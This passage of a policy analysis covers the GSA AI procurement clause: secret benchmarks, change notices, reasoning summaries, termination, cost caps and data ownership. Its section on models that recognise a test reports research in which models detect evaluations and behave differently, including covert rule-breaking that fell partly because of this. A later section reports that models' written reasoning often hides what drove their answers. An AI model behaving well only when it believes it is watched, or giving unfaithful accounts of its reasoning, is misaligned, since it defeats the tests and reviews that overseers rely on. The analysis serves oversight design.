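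ITI got much of the deletion it wanted. However, *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) found that the government can still request documents and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles", even though the clause no longer lists them. A vendor that receives such a request has to look elsewhere for what the principles mean, most likely in the executive order, so GSA may have brought DEI back into the contract indirectly. The effect should be limited, because handing over documents about a principle is a much lighter duty than complying with it.

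The government also kept the right, in the same words GSA had used in March, to test models for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and other factors of its choosing. "Unsolicited" is a helpful limit, because it should exclude a partisan speech that an employee asked for. A sensible test would give the model ordinary office tasks and count how often it gives a political opinion nobody asked for, as Grok did in May 2025. That would be easier to define than neutrality on every disputed question. But the clause does not commit the government to this reading, and its freedom to add other factors weakens the limit.

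Tillipman responded to the new text with "Hallelujah". She noted that GSA's options were limited while the executive order remained in force, and she thought the changes showed how unworkable the requirement had been, both technically and as a contract term. Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, was more cautious. She supported testing models for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant, and feared that officials could use the phrase to reject companies whose views they disliked. Anex-Ries expected the shorter version to do much less harm, but he thought an administration with a political agenda could still interpret "objectivity" broadly and pressure a vendor.

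McSherry's concern is well founded, but the October text gives an official who dislikes a model's answers fewer grounds for objecting than the June draft did. The official can no longer cite a ban on partisan judgments or a duty to ensure neutrality. The vendor can respond with evidence of its efforts, and the official would have to explain why those efforts were unreasonable.

However, the requirement could return in individual orders. OMB's memo still tells agencies to include terms on both principles whenever they order an LLM, and GSA's October wording covers mainly the first. An agency that considers this insufficient may add a neutrality term. Vendors should therefore check each order for such terms at least until the memo expires in December 2027, and possibly longer, because the executive order has no expiry date.

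## Government tests, change notices and penalties

Many of the clause's duties begin once an agency is using the LLM. The government may test it, and the vendor must report changes and security incidents and supply a record of the steps behind each answer. If the LLM is unsatisfactory, the agency can suspend it, or end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the LLM.

### Tests with undisclosed benchmarks

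GSA's March draft let the government test a system "at any time" with its own benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks for scoring a model. The tests covered the system as government users receive it, including the system prompt and other software around the model. The vendor had to provide tools for running the tests automatically. The government could share the results to help the vendor fix problems, but it did not have to disclose the questions or the scoring method. Jenner & Block noted that the June draft still allowed tests without warning.

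The June draft had one exception to this secrecy. According to ACT, if the government terminated a contract because the vendor had failed to correct a breach of the unbiased AI principles, it had to disclose the data and methods it relied on. ACT objected that this disclosure would come too late, since a company could spend months adjusting its model to a reasonable reading of the principles and then fail because the agency read them differently. ACT expected vendors to raise prices to cover the risk and some small firms to stay out of the market.

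Keeping the tests secret also makes a mistaken result harder to challenge. An LLM's answers vary, so an acceptable model can fail a test by chance. If the agency tests once a month and such a model has a 5 percent chance of failing each test, independently of the others, the probability of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 percent. A vendor could repeat the test to show that the failure was a fluke, but only if it knew the questions and the scoring.

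The government's best reply is that a vendor can train a model for a test it has seen, as ACT itself acknowledged. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examined this problem on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on models' answers. It estimated that training on even limited data from the site could improve a model's performance on similar questions by up to 112 percent, a gain that may not carry over to an agency's work. BSA's proposal to use widely available tests has the same weakness, because developers have already had the chance to prepare for them.

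The March draft addressed part of this problem by classifying the benchmarks as Government Data, which vendors may not use for training. The tests run on the vendor's production system, so the vendor receives the questions each time. It could keep and study them to prepare for the next round, and the government might never find out.

ACT proposed a compromise under which the government would provide a "high-level and immutable description" of its tests when the parties sign the contract. An agency could say, for example, that it will count unrequested political opinions and false statements about benefit rules. It could also publish the pass mark but keep the questions secret, as many professional examiners do. Vendors would then know most of what they need to. But an immutable description would be too rigid for a contract lasting several years, because the agency may discover a fault that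 nobody anticipated. It would be enough for the agency to give vendors advance notice of new test topics.

The October text keeps the right to test, but the vendor now only has to make "best efforts" to provide the testing tools, according to the technology blogger Zava (2026) in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*. Neither Zava nor Will mentions a new duty to disclose the benchmarks in advance.

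### Models that recognize a test

A speaker at the July listening session, whom Alston & Bird did not name, said that models may recognize when they are being tested. Research published in 2025 supports the point, and keeping the tests secret does not solve the problem.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best-performing model, scored 0.83, meaning that if given one transcript of each kind, it would rate the real test as more likely to be a test 83 percent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

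*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, suggests that some models behave differently when they recognize a test. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of these actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model often mentioned in its reasoning that it was probably being tested, and further experiments showed that this belief itself reduced covert actions. The researchers could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

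These results matter more for GSA's tests of bias and safety than for its tests of factual accuracy. Recognizing a factual test doesn't supply the answers, but a model could more easily change its behavior in a bias or safety test, where it is able to give either a good or a bad response. Keeping the questions secret may not prevent this, because a model can recognize an unfamiliar test by its style. A better precaution is to write test prompts that resemble employees' ordinary requests and send them through ordinary accounts. GSA's decision to test the deployed system also helps, since a separate test copy could give the model or the vendor another clue that a test is under way.

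### Notice of changes to the model

A model may behave differently after it passes a test because the vendor has updated it. The clause therefore requires several kinds of notice, with different deadlines.

| Event | Deadline for the notice |
|---|---|
| Planned material change (March and June drafts) | 30 days before the change |
| Change that worsens bias, safeguards or performance | 7 days after the vendor identifies it |
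| Confirmed or suspected security incident | 72 hours after the vendor discovers it |
| Another company retires a model that the vendor uses (October text) | 5 business days after that company notifies the vendor |

The June draft required 30 days' notice for changes such as adding or replacing an LLM, changing how the vendor protects data, and modifying a system to comply with another government's requirements, according to Alston & Bird. At the July session, Palantir's Menaka Kalaskar called the seven-day and 30-day notices "unworkable" for companies that sell software as an online service, FedScoop reported. These companies update one shared product for all their customers, often many times a day. To give one agency 30 days' notice, they may have to delay an update for everyone or maintain a separate version.

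That is a good objection to advance notice of small updates, but a weak one for a new model, because replacing the model can change every answer an agency receives and a vendor usually plans the switch weeks ahead.

The June draft did not clearly separate the two. It defined a material change as any modification that "could affect the trustworthiness, security, or operational integrity" of the contract. ACT pointed out that almost any software change could meet that definition. It cited a mistyped command that disrupted Amazon's storage service and a Cisco failure that began with a change to an error message. Automated tools also adjust a system's computing resources many times an hour. ACT estimated that a contractor might have to report hundreds or thousands of changes a day, including those of its subcontractors, to an officer who did not know how the system worked.

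ACT's examples also show why such reports would be of little use. Nobody at Amazon expected the command to cause an outage, so a notice 30 days earlier would not have warned customers. ACT also cited a fault at the internet company Fastly that went unnoticed for weeks before it caused an outage. An officer reading a list of routine updates would have had little chance of finding it.

A second drafting problem could have made the duty broader still. The June draft set out what vendors had to do if they made a change without enough advance notice, for example in an emergency. ACT thought the placement of the word "or" could make this paragraph cover every unannounced change, material or not, though it admitted that GSA probably did not intend this. A contracting officer would probably have read the paragraph together with the rest of the section, but GSA could have removed the doubt by adding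 the word "material".

ACT wanted to define a material change as one "likely to affect" the contract's trustworthiness, security or integrity, given the system's importance and the degree of risk. This is a better test than whether a change "could" affect them, although it relies on the vendor's judgment. A short list of changes that always count, beginning with a new model, would have limited that discretion.

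#### The seven-day notice

Vendors had less reason to object to the seven-day notice. Under the March draft, the seven days began when the vendor identified the harmful change, and Zava reports that the same is true of the October version. A company can therefore release an update first and report any harm later, although some summaries make the notice sound like an advance warning. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the vendor evaluated it and any harm found.

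The weakness of this rule is that a vendor that tests each update for bias will sometimes have to send a notice, while one that never checks for harm may never send any because it has identified none. The government's own tests can catch some of the harm that the second vendor misses, but only after employees have begun using the worse version.

GSA addressed part of ACT's complaint in October. Will quotes the new trigger as a "material change that materially increases" bias, weakens safeguards or degrades performance. The wording is clumsy, but it excludes routine updates that have none of these effects. Will and Zava do not mention the general 30-day notice in their accounts of the October text, so GSA may have dropped it.

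#### Time to try the replacement

The clause also gives agencies time to compare an old model with its successor. The March draft and the October text require the vendor to use reasonable efforts to offer access to both models for at least 30 days before replacing a major version and 15 days before replacing a minor one. An agency can use this time to run the same documents through both models and look for differences.

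A platform provider cannot keep the old model available if the model's developer switches it off. The October text allows for this. When another company controls the retirement, the vendor must pass on the news within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it becomes available.

Zava mentions a model retirement that shows how the deadline might work. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30 and recommended a newer model. A platform provider subject to the October terms would have had until October 7 to tell its government customers. Notice on that date would have left them 54 days, enough for the full 30-day comparison if the provider offered the new model promptly. If Anthropic had given only a month's notice, those customers could have lost several days of the comparison even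 if the provider met its deadline.

### Security incidents

Vendors must report security incidents sooner than changes. Under the March draft, a contractor had 72 hours from discovering a confirmed or suspected incident to notify the contracting officer and complete a form for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The first notice had to include what the contractor knew about the data affected, the steps already taken and the time needed for a full repair. The contractor then had to send daily updates until it resolved the problem. GSA kept the 72-hour deadline in June.

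A contractor also had to preserve logs and other evidence for at least 90 days after an incident. ACT pointed out that this could conflict with the duty to delete government data when the contract ends. If an incident occurred a month before the contract ended, the contractor might have to choose between destroying evidence and keeping data it no longer had a license to hold. The March draft let the government postpone deletion in writing, but the contractor would still have depended on an official remembering to do so. A sentence giving the 90-day rule priority over the deletion duty would have solved the problem.

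Some speakers in July wanted incident reports to also cover actions a model takes on its own initiative. The March draft borrowed its definition of an incident from a federal information security law. That definition covers events that endanger information or systems "without lawful authority", as well as violations of law or security policy. If an LLM agent with permission to edit an agency's case files deleted a hundred of them by mistake, a vendor could argue that no incident had occurred, because the agent was authorized to edit the files and there was no intruder. The seven-day notice would not apply either, because nobody had changed the model. This gap matters more as agencies let LLMs act on files instead of only answering questions about them.

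### Summaries of intermediate steps

An LLM system may choose among models, search a database, read some of the results and write out its reasoning before it answers. The March draft required the system to summarize these steps and make the summary available to the government. The summary had to cover the main actions and decisions, explain why the system chose a particular model, and give links and excerpts for the sources the system used.

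The speaker who requested full reasoning traces in July warned that summaries alone may give a "false sense of security". Alston & Bird did not name this speaker either.

The speaker was right about the false reassurance. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. In the other cases, the written reasoning left out something that had affected the answer.

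A similar omission could mislead an agency. If a note in a benefits file calls the applicant dishonest, an LLM might recommend rejection because of the note but write in its summary that a pay slip is missing. An official who checked only the summary would think the recommendation had a legitimate basis.

Even specialists often mistake a model's written reasoning for an explanation of its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) reviewed research papers that used chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Sixteen of the 42 medical AI papers and 17 of the 27 papers on autonomous systems treated CoT as a way to interpret the model. Contracting officers and caseworkers may well make the same mistake.

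*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, for every model in the study, the model's explanations helped an observer predict its behavior on related questions. The results also suggested that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks. An explanation can therefore give an official a useful lead, though it is poor proof of why the model rejected a particular claim.

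Access to the full reasoning would not fix the problem, because Chen and colleagues found the omissions in the models' unsummarized reasoning. Many vendors could not provide the full reasoning anyway. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 LessWrong forum post, notes that the newer Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models it tested reveal only a summary. A platform provider that buys access to one of these models does not receive the full text, so it cannot pass it on.

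Other parts of the required summary are more reliable because ordinary software can record which files the system opened, which model it used and which search results it retrieved, without relying on the model's explanation. In the benefits case, this record would show that the system had read the note, even if the model's explanation omitted it.

GSA moved in this direction in October. According to Zava, the summary must cover recorded actions, the choice of model, the sources retrieved and any access by human reviewers, to the extent that the system performs and records these functions. The clause also states that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". This caveat directly addresses the July warning, provided the officials who use the summaries know about it. If a product lacks a required function when the contract is awarded, the vendor may offer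 a temporary substitute while making best efforts to develop the function.

### Suspension and termination

The government's quickest remedy for a bad test result is to stop using the LLM. The March and June drafts allowed it to suspend use "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed", while the October text allows it to do so "at any time".

The new wording is worse for vendors because they can no longer argue that a suspension requires a performance problem or must end once they fix it. But agencies have good reason to want this power. An official who suspects a data leak should not have to prove poor performance before switching the system off. The cost to the vendor depends largely on how the agency pays. If the agency has bought an annual subscription, it may have paid for a tool it is not using. If it pays per use, the vendor loses income from the first day of the suspension.

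Termination for cause is more serious, because it ends the contract on the ground that the vendor has failed to perform. Crowell & Moring reported that the June draft required the government to give the vendor written notice and a chance to fix the problem. But ACT complained that the draft set no minimum time between telling a vendor that its LLM had failed and ending the contract.

The length of the cure period matters because some repairs take much longer than others. The government's standard cure notice has traditionally given contractors at least ten days. A vendor can rewrite a system prompt in that time, but retraining and retesting a model may take months. A platform provider may also have to wait for a developer that has many larger customers. ACT asked for "a reasonable amount of time", which would accommodate these differences better than a fixed number of days. Adding a minimum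 would also have protected vendors from officials who set too short a deadline.

Palantir objected that contractors would bear all the risk of an official's judgment, according to Will. The concern had a basis in the June draft, which let an official choose a secret test, decide what counted as a failure and judge whether the vendor had corrected it. The vendor would then pay for removing the system.

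"All the risk" is still an overstatement, because a contractor can challenge a termination before a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims. Under the government's standard commercial terms, an improper termination for cause becomes a termination for convenience, which entitles the contractor to payment for the work it has done and certain other costs. The June draft's disclosure exception would have given the vendor the test methods it needed for such a case. But litigation can take years, and a suspension could hurt the vendor without giving it a termination to challenge. Palantir can wait for a judgment more easily than ACT's typical member, which has fewer than ten developers.

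### The cap on decommissioning costs

Decommissioning costs are what the government spends to remove an AI system after ending the contract. They might include the cost of disconnecting the LLM from other software and moving records out of it. The March draft made the vendor liable for all "reasonable" decommissioning costs, with no maximum, if an agency terminated the contract for cause because the vendor had failed to follow the unbiased AI principles.

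In June, GSA limited the vendor's share to a percentage of the contract value but left the percentage blank. Without a figure, vendors could not use the cap to price a bid or buy insurance. This may explain why some speakers in July still complained of uncapped liability.

The October text fills in the cap on decommissioning costs. Will reports that after a termination for cause, the vendor pays the actual costs up to 25 percent of the value of the affected task or delivery order.

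Suppose an agency places a $4 million order for an LLM tool, terminates it for cause and spends $1.5 million removing the tool. The vendor owes at most a quarter of the order, or $1 million, so the agency has to cover the other $500,000. The vendor could have owed the full $1.5 million under the March draft, and nobody could have calculated the amount under the June draft. If this order were the whole contract, a 10 percent cap would have limited the vendor's bill to $400,000, while a 40 percent cap would have left the vendor paying the full $1.5 million.

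GSA's decision to base the cap on the affected order may matter as much as the percentage. A vendor on a governmentwide contract may have many orders from different agencies. If it had ten orders of $4 million each, a cap of 25 percent of the total contract value would be $10 million, far more than the cost of removing the tool in the example. Because the cap is based only on the affected order, a dispute with one agency does not put the value of the vendor's other orders at risk. But if several agencies terminated their orders over the same fault, the vendor could owe up to a quarter of the value of each.

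The cap also gives the agency some reason to consider the cost of termination, but only when the cost of removing the tool exceeds the cap. If removal cost $600,000, the vendor would owe all of it. If it cost $1.5 million, the agency would have to pay $500,000 itself, which might encourage it to give the vendor more time to fix the problem.

Knowing the most a vendor could owe makes it easier to assess ACT's prediction that vendors would raise their prices. If the vendor in the example thought it had a 2 percent chance of owing $1 million, the expected cost would be $20,000, or half a percent of the order. A large company could easily absorb that. A small firm with a 10 percent profit margin would make $400,000 on the order, so one termination could cost it two and a half times its profit. The firm might reasonably decline the order even if it thought termination unlikely.

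The vendor could also owe more than the $1 million. The cap that Will describes applies to decommissioning costs, but the government's standard commercial terms allow other remedies after a termination for cause, which can include the extra cost of buying a replacement. If a comparable tool cost $700,000 more for the rest of the period, the agency could try to recover that amount as well.

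## Ownership and handling of government data

When an agency uses an LLM, it supplies documents and questions, and the vendor supplies the model and often some reference material. The answers can contain material from both. BSA accepted that the government should own its data but objected to how much else GSA's definitions gave the government.

### Who owned what in the June draft

The June draft sorted the material in an LLM system into four main categories, which the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement quoted or described in its comment.

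| Term | What it covered | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Data inputs | Everything submitted to the LLM "and related operational systems" by or for the government, such as prompts, documents, email addresses and account details | Government |
| Data outputs | Everything the LLM generates under the contract, such as answers, logs, metadata and actions | Government |
| Background Data | The contractor's "pre-existing proprietary content", knowledge bases and other intellectual property that the LLM may draw on | Contractor, "in its original form" |
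| Custom developments | Changes, configurations and enhancements made under the contract, including customized models | Government |

Government Data consisted of inputs and outputs. The contractor could use it only to perform the contract, to provide support, and for other purposes the contracting officer authorized in writing. Any intellectual property rights the contractor obtained in the data, or in improvements or feedback based on it, passed automatically to the government. Crowell & Moring noted that the contractor kept the LLM and the base models.

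Most of these terms were already in GSA's March draft. In June, GSA added Background Data and widened the definition of inputs to include "related operational systems", which it did not define. The Coalition warned that the phrase could cover any system in a contractor's technology that interacts with the LLM. PSC welcomed the protection for contractors' intellectual property but still asked GSA to narrow the government's ownership.

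### Training, storage and deletion

The June draft prohibited contractors from using Government Data to train, fine-tune or otherwise improve an LLM for other customers or for "any commercial or noncommercial purposes". A model can memorize passages from its training text and repeat them to someone else, and the agency could not undo such a leak. BSA objected to GSA's terms on separating and removing data because, it said, nobody can isolate or remove particular data from a trained model. That is also a strong reason to keep the data out of training.

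The ban on training with an agency's prompts and documents was not unusual. Many major vendors already promise not to train on customers' inputs and outputs, according to *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* (Tillipman, 2026). GSA's definition of outputs covered much more than those promises, including logs, metadata and other traces of use.

BSA raised a better objection about improvements that benefit only the agency. Read literally, the ban could stop a contractor from fine-tuning a model on an agency's documents for that agency's use, or from testing whether a tool retrieves the right files. GSA probably did not intend this, and one more sentence in the clause would have made that clear. GSA allowed contractors to use the data to perform the contract and expected some contracts to produce customized models.

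BSA wanted contractors to be allowed to use an agency's inputs and outputs to improve their general products, provided this did not identify the government or disclose its confidential information to others. The contractor would decide whether it had met these conditions, and the agency would have no practical way to check.

The storage rules were stricter than an ordinary requirement to keep data in the United States. The March draft prohibited contractors from storing, sending or accessing Government Data outside "agreed-upon premises or authorized services" without the agency's written consent. A support engineer could therefore have breached the rule just by opening a file from an unapproved location. According to the law firm PilieroMazza, the June version allowed agreed premises and services with FedRAMP authorization, and gave the contracting officer a say in approving them.

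Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding Requirements for Government Contractors* (2026) describes two further duties in the June draft. Contractors had to keep Government Data separate from other customers' data, and to delete it securely and certify the deletion in writing. In the March version, the deletion duty applied when the contract ended and covered backups and "derivatives". The contractor had to provide tools for exporting documents and conversations in open formats, so an agency could take its own copy before the contract ended.

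BSA objected that contractors keep some data for audits, lawsuits and security, and that FedRAMP requires them to retain certain usage logs. Those logs may mix records from many customers, which would make it difficult to delete one customer's records on request. These are good reasons to delay deletion, but not to exempt contractors from it generally. GSA could have let contractors keep such records for a fixed period, banned any other use of them during that time and required the deletion certificate at the end.

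### "Eyes off" handling

GSA also wanted to keep vendors' employees from reading what agencies submit. The March draft required "eyes off" procedures, under which employees could view Government Data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident. The vendor had to justify each instance and log it where the government could see it. The June draft was more specific. It required automated processing "without human content review", technical barriers that stop personnel from viewing the data during normal operations, and audit logs that do not display the data.

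The Coalition pointed out that consultants on professional services contracts have to read the model's outputs to do their work, but those outputs are Government Data, so the restriction covers them. It asked GSA to apply the restriction only to the staff of developers and operators who can reach the data through the underlying system. This was a fair correction, and the October exemption for tools that a contractor uses internally removes most of these cases.

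The Coalition also asked whether vendors' employees could still review data for safety, misuse or quality. Automated filters sometimes flag harmless conversations, and a person may have to read one to find out whether anything is wrong. An agency that investigates drug trafficking, for example, will ask questions that trigger a filter. If nobody at the vendor may read the flagged conversations, the vendor has to either ignore the flags or risk blocking an investigator. Letting the agency review its own flagged conversations would be better, because it knows what its employees are working on.

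The June draft also had conflicting requirements for logs. It called for audit logs without government data, but also for tools to keep detailed records of processing and summaries of the model's intermediate steps. A log can show that an employee opened a file at 10:05 without revealing its contents, but a summary that quotes the model's sources may be quoting the agency's files. BSA suggested keeping the logs that agencies use in a separate place, where only authorized government users could normally see the data. This would preserve both the agency's records and the restriction on the vendor's staff.

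### A reference library that becomes an output

The Coalition's most important objection was that a contractor could lose its own material by using it in an answer. It called the problem "a circular dynamic". Suppose a company sells a question-and-answer tool to an agency that maintains federal buildings. The company has spent ten years writing repair guides for boilers, pumps and elevators. An employee uploads a boiler's maintenance record and asks why the boiler keeps shutting down. Under the June draft, the following would happen:

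1. The software searches the company's guides, finds a relevant page and gives it to the model along with the employee's question and the maintenance record. This technique is known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). At this point, the page is Background Data and belongs to the company.
2. The model writes an answer. It copies three sentences from the page, paraphrases a fourth and concludes from the maintenance record that a valve is probably faulty.
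3. The whole answer is a data output, because the definition applied "regardless of whether such output incorporates or is derived from Background Data".
4. The government owns the answer, and any rights that the company has in it pass to the government "immediately upon creation".
5. The company still owns the guide "in its original form", but this does not clearly protect the paraphrase or the copied sentences in their new setting.

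The Coalition concluded that the company's intellectual property could pass to the government without payment or negotiation. That is a reasonable reading of the text, although in practice the company would lose very little from one answer. It could still sell its guides, and the June draft did not give the agency ownership of the whole library.

The loss could grow as more employees used the tool. If 1,000 employees each asked 20 questions a year and each answer copied three sentences, the government would acquire 60,000 copied sentences a year. Many would be duplicates, but the sentences together might include much of the library. The government would own them and could give them to a competing contractor.

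GSA had a reason to disregard the origin of an output. An agency needs to be able to use an answer in a memo or a repair order without checking which sentences came from the vendor, and a vendor that owned part of every answer could interfere with that use. But a right to use the vendor's sentences would meet this need without the agency owning them.

The Coalition's proposed remedy would have given the government too little ownership, limiting it to new content that "does not constitute or derive from" the contractor's Background Data. The diagnosis of the faulty valve derives partly from the repair guide, so the agency might not own even the part of the answer about its own boiler. BSA proposed a better rule, under which the government would own the new intellectual property in an output but not material that already belonged to someone else.

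BSA's version also covered third-party material. An employee might upload an engineering standard or a magazine article, and the AI's answer might quote it. The contractor cannot transfer rights it does not have, even if the contract requires it to.

BSA also feared that the government would own a product's built-in commands, such as "view status update", because outputs included any "action produced by the LLM". This example was less persuasive, since owning the record of one suggested action would not normally give the government the command itself. Even so, GSA did not need such broad wording.

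The Coalition also identified a gap in the definition of Background Data, which covers only "pre-existing" material. If the company wrote a guide to elevators with its own money after signing the contract, the guide might not qualify. The FAR's ordinary data-rights terms protect material that a contractor develops at private expense, even after the award. The June definition of inputs excluded independently developed information, so the omission from Background Data may have been accidental.

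### BSA's fraud-detection example

BSA raised a similar concern about who would own custom software developments. In its example, a contractor improves a fraud-detection feature for its customers around the world and makes minor adaptations for a government customer. BSA feared that the government would own the improvement, which would prevent the contractor from offering it to anyone else.

The global feature should have fallen outside the March definition, which covered only work "developed specifically for the Government under this contract". The adaptations are a harder case. The contractor might write a rule to detect duplicate claims for a benefits agency, then realize that it would also work for private insurers. Both drafts reserved custom developments for the government's exclusive use and barred the contractor from otherwise benefiting from them without written permission.

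IPWatchdog's *Seizing the Secret Sauce* (2026) explains why contractors worry about even small adaptations. System prompts, workflows and similar know-how are unlikely to qualify for patents and often cannot be copyrighted, so companies protect them mainly as trade secrets. If the government owned this material and disclosed it, the contractor might have no other legal protection. The concern is strongest for a contractor that has adapted a prompt library it uses for all its customers.

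BSA wanted to exclude any improvement that a contractor makes generally available or "could make generally available". The word "could" would exempt nearly everything, including a model fine-tuned on confidential case files, because a contractor could in principle offer such a model to other customers.

The Coalition proposed instead that the government receive unlimited rights to use, modify and share custom developments, while the contractor kept the right to use them elsewhere. This would work for the duplicate-claims rule, since the benefits agency loses nothing if an insurer uses the rule too. But letting the contractor reuse the model fine-tuned on case files would be dangerous, because the model might reveal their contents to another customer. GSA could have kept exclusive government use only for developments that contain or reveal Government Data and applied the Coalition's proposal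 to the rest.

The June draft gave the government ownership of all feedback on the LLM and prohibited contractors from using feedback that contained Government Data and confidential information to improve their systems. The Coalition argued that, under the draft, a contractor could not repair a defect in its commercial product that it found during government work. This overstated the ban, which would not have covered feedback without such information, such as an automated report that an export button had crashed. But the contractor might still have worried about who owned the repair, because the draft also transferred rights in "improvements, enhancements, feedback, or derivative works".

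Wiley's list of notable changes to the October definitions does not mention custom developments. The ownership problem in BSA's example therefore probably remains.

### What logs can reveal

Vendors record information about how their systems run, known as telemetry, to find faults, detect attacks and decide how much computing power they need. The June definition of outputs included logs and metadata but excluded technical data such as token counts (a measure of how much text the model processes) and processing times. The exclusion applied only if the data contained no "Government information or Government usage context", and GSA defined neither term.

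The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had already objected to the breadth of the March definitions, which it feared would cover telemetry and system logs. BSA said in July that if telemetry counted as Government Data, the rules on storage, human access, deletion and flowdowns would all apply to it. A vendor might then have to rebuild a service that thousands of customers share, and its security staff might find attacks harder to detect. BSA added that vendors cannot always prevent users from typing confidential information into fields that end up in logs.

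Still, logs can reveal confidential work even when they contain none of a document's text. Suppose an agency that regulates medical devices normally uploads 50 documents a day to an LLM. One week, its heart-implant team uploads 2,000 and works through the night. The vendor's logs show only team accounts, times and file sizes, and each entry reveals little on its own. But someone who saw the whole pattern might guess that the agency was preparing a recall and sell the manufacturer's shares before the announcement.

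Tillipman called such behavioral traces "data dust" and distinguished them from the telemetry a vendor needs to keep a service running. A vendor could keep a promise not to train on the agency's data and still study these traces to design its next product or bid for the agency's next contract.

In March, Tillipman doubted that ownership was the best remedy. Ownership gives the government an advantage because the vendor must get permission and the government doesn't have to prove misuse. But a vendor can't hand over an insight into an agency's habits as it would an object. Tillipman thought restrictions on use, audit rights and the ability to switch providers would address the problem more directly, though she acknowledged that most agencies lack the capacity to enforce them.

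### Tillipman's three-part test

BSA considered "government usage context" so vague that it could apply to almost any measurement of government use. Tillipman (2026), in *The Most Important Phrase in GSA’s Revised AI Clause Has No Definition*, agreed that the term was too vague but wanted GSA to define it in a way that would protect agencies. She had proposed a test at the July listening session, and her August article set out its three questions:

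1. Does the information exist in this form because the government used the system under the contract?
2. Does it reveal how the government works, and not only how the system performed?
3. If no single record does so, do the records together reasonably support a material inference about the government's nonpublic activities, workloads, priorities or methods?

The test applies to a particular record or pattern, because the same type of record can be harmless in one place and revealing in another. Tillipman also wanted vendors to apply the third question before collecting data, by asking what the collection could reasonably reveal. GSA's own AI service for agencies, USAi, already sets different rules in advance for different types of system data, which suggests the approach is practical.

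GSA adopted nearly the same test in October. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that "Government Usage Context" now means a record or set of records that exists because the government used the LLM under the contract. The record or set must also reveal how the government works or reasonably support a "material inference" about its nonpublic activities, workloads, priorities or methods.

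The next table applies this definition to some records that the medical-device agency's vendor might keep.

| Record | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The temperature of a shared server | Not usage context | The record would exist without the agency |
| The processing time of one request | Probably not usage context | It shows how the system performed and almost nothing about the agency |
| The number of documents each team uploads every day | Probably usage context | A sudden change could reveal an investigation |
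| The tasks that employees repeatedly abandon | Usage context | The pattern shows what the agency needs and cannot yet do |

BSA had asked GSA to confirm that combining or de-identifying telemetry does not by itself turn it into Government Data. The October definition is less favorable to vendors, because harmless records can become usage context when viewed together. GSA was right to include such patterns, because they reveal the recall. An average across thousands of customers would reveal far less about the agency, so a vendor could still use such an average to plan its computing capacity.

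Will reported that Tillipman was "obviously thrilled" with the new definition but saw more work ahead. Two questions from her August article are still open: whether "the Government" means a single agency or the whole government, and how important an inference must be to count as "material". The first matters because a pattern may reveal little about the whole government but a lot about one regulator. The vendor will usually answer both questions first, inside its own systems, and the agency may never learn how the vendor classified a record.

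The June draft also did not specify whether a vendor could apply a general lesson learned from protected data to a commercial product. For example, a vendor whose contract requires it to find out why an agency's employees abandon a form might discover that they give up when the tool asks for too much information at once. The vendor may use that finding to fix the agency's form, but it is unclear whether it may use it to improve its own products.

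Tillipman suggested borrowing from the FAR's rules on organizational conflicts of interest, which address contractors that gain an unfair advantage from nonpublic information. If the same people worked on the agency's system and the commercial product, the government could infer misuse. The vendor could rebut that inference with dated product plans or proof that separate teams had done the work. Large vendors could manage this fairly easily, but a company with three engineers cannot assign separate teams.

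### The library example under the October text

In October, GSA changed two definitions, which fixed much of the circularity problem the Coalition had raised. Background Data now includes material that "existed prior to, or was developed independently of" the contract, so the building-repair company keeps its elevator guide as well as its older guides. Data outputs now exclude "underlying Background Data and third-party proprietary data".

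When the agency's employee asks about the boiler, the government still owns the new parts of the answer, including the diagnosis of the faulty valve, but the three copied sentences remain the company's property. If the employee had uploaded an engineering standard and the answer had quoted it, the quotation would still belong to the standard's publisher.

The company could still argue that the paraphrased sentence is underlying Background Data in different words, while the agency could argue that the model generated new text. The October text also leaves the agency with answers that have more than one owner. A summary of the sources the system retrieved could help identify the copied passages, but an employee who pastes an answer into a memo will seldom check it. An agency that plans to publish answers or share them with other contractors should therefore make sure its order gives it the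 right to use the vendor's material that way.

The October access terms for hosting, support and security providers also address BSA's complaint that the June draft did not expressly allow the use of Government Data for security. If someone attacks the repair tool, a security firm can examine the agency's logs. The terms are less clear on whether the firm may use what it learns to protect other customers, because they allow access "only to the extent necessary" for the agency's contract.

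The meaning of "independently" may cause the most difficult disputes. Suppose the company sees from its logs that the agency's employees keep asking about heat pumps, which the company's library does not cover, and writes a new guide with its own money. The guide contains nothing from the agency's files, so the company would call it Background Data. But the company wrote it in response to questions that revealed what the agency was working on, so the agency could argue that the company did not develop the guide independently of the contract and was not permitted to use the agency's data this way.

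## The government's license and vendors' usage policies

The vendor still owns its model under the clause, so the agency needs a license to use it. Software licenses usually come with conditions, and AI companies put many of theirs in a usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with a model, such as write malware or secretly track people. GSA's March draft overrode these policies by licensing agencies to use the system for any lawful purpose and prohibiting the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's policies.

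### A license for any lawful purpose

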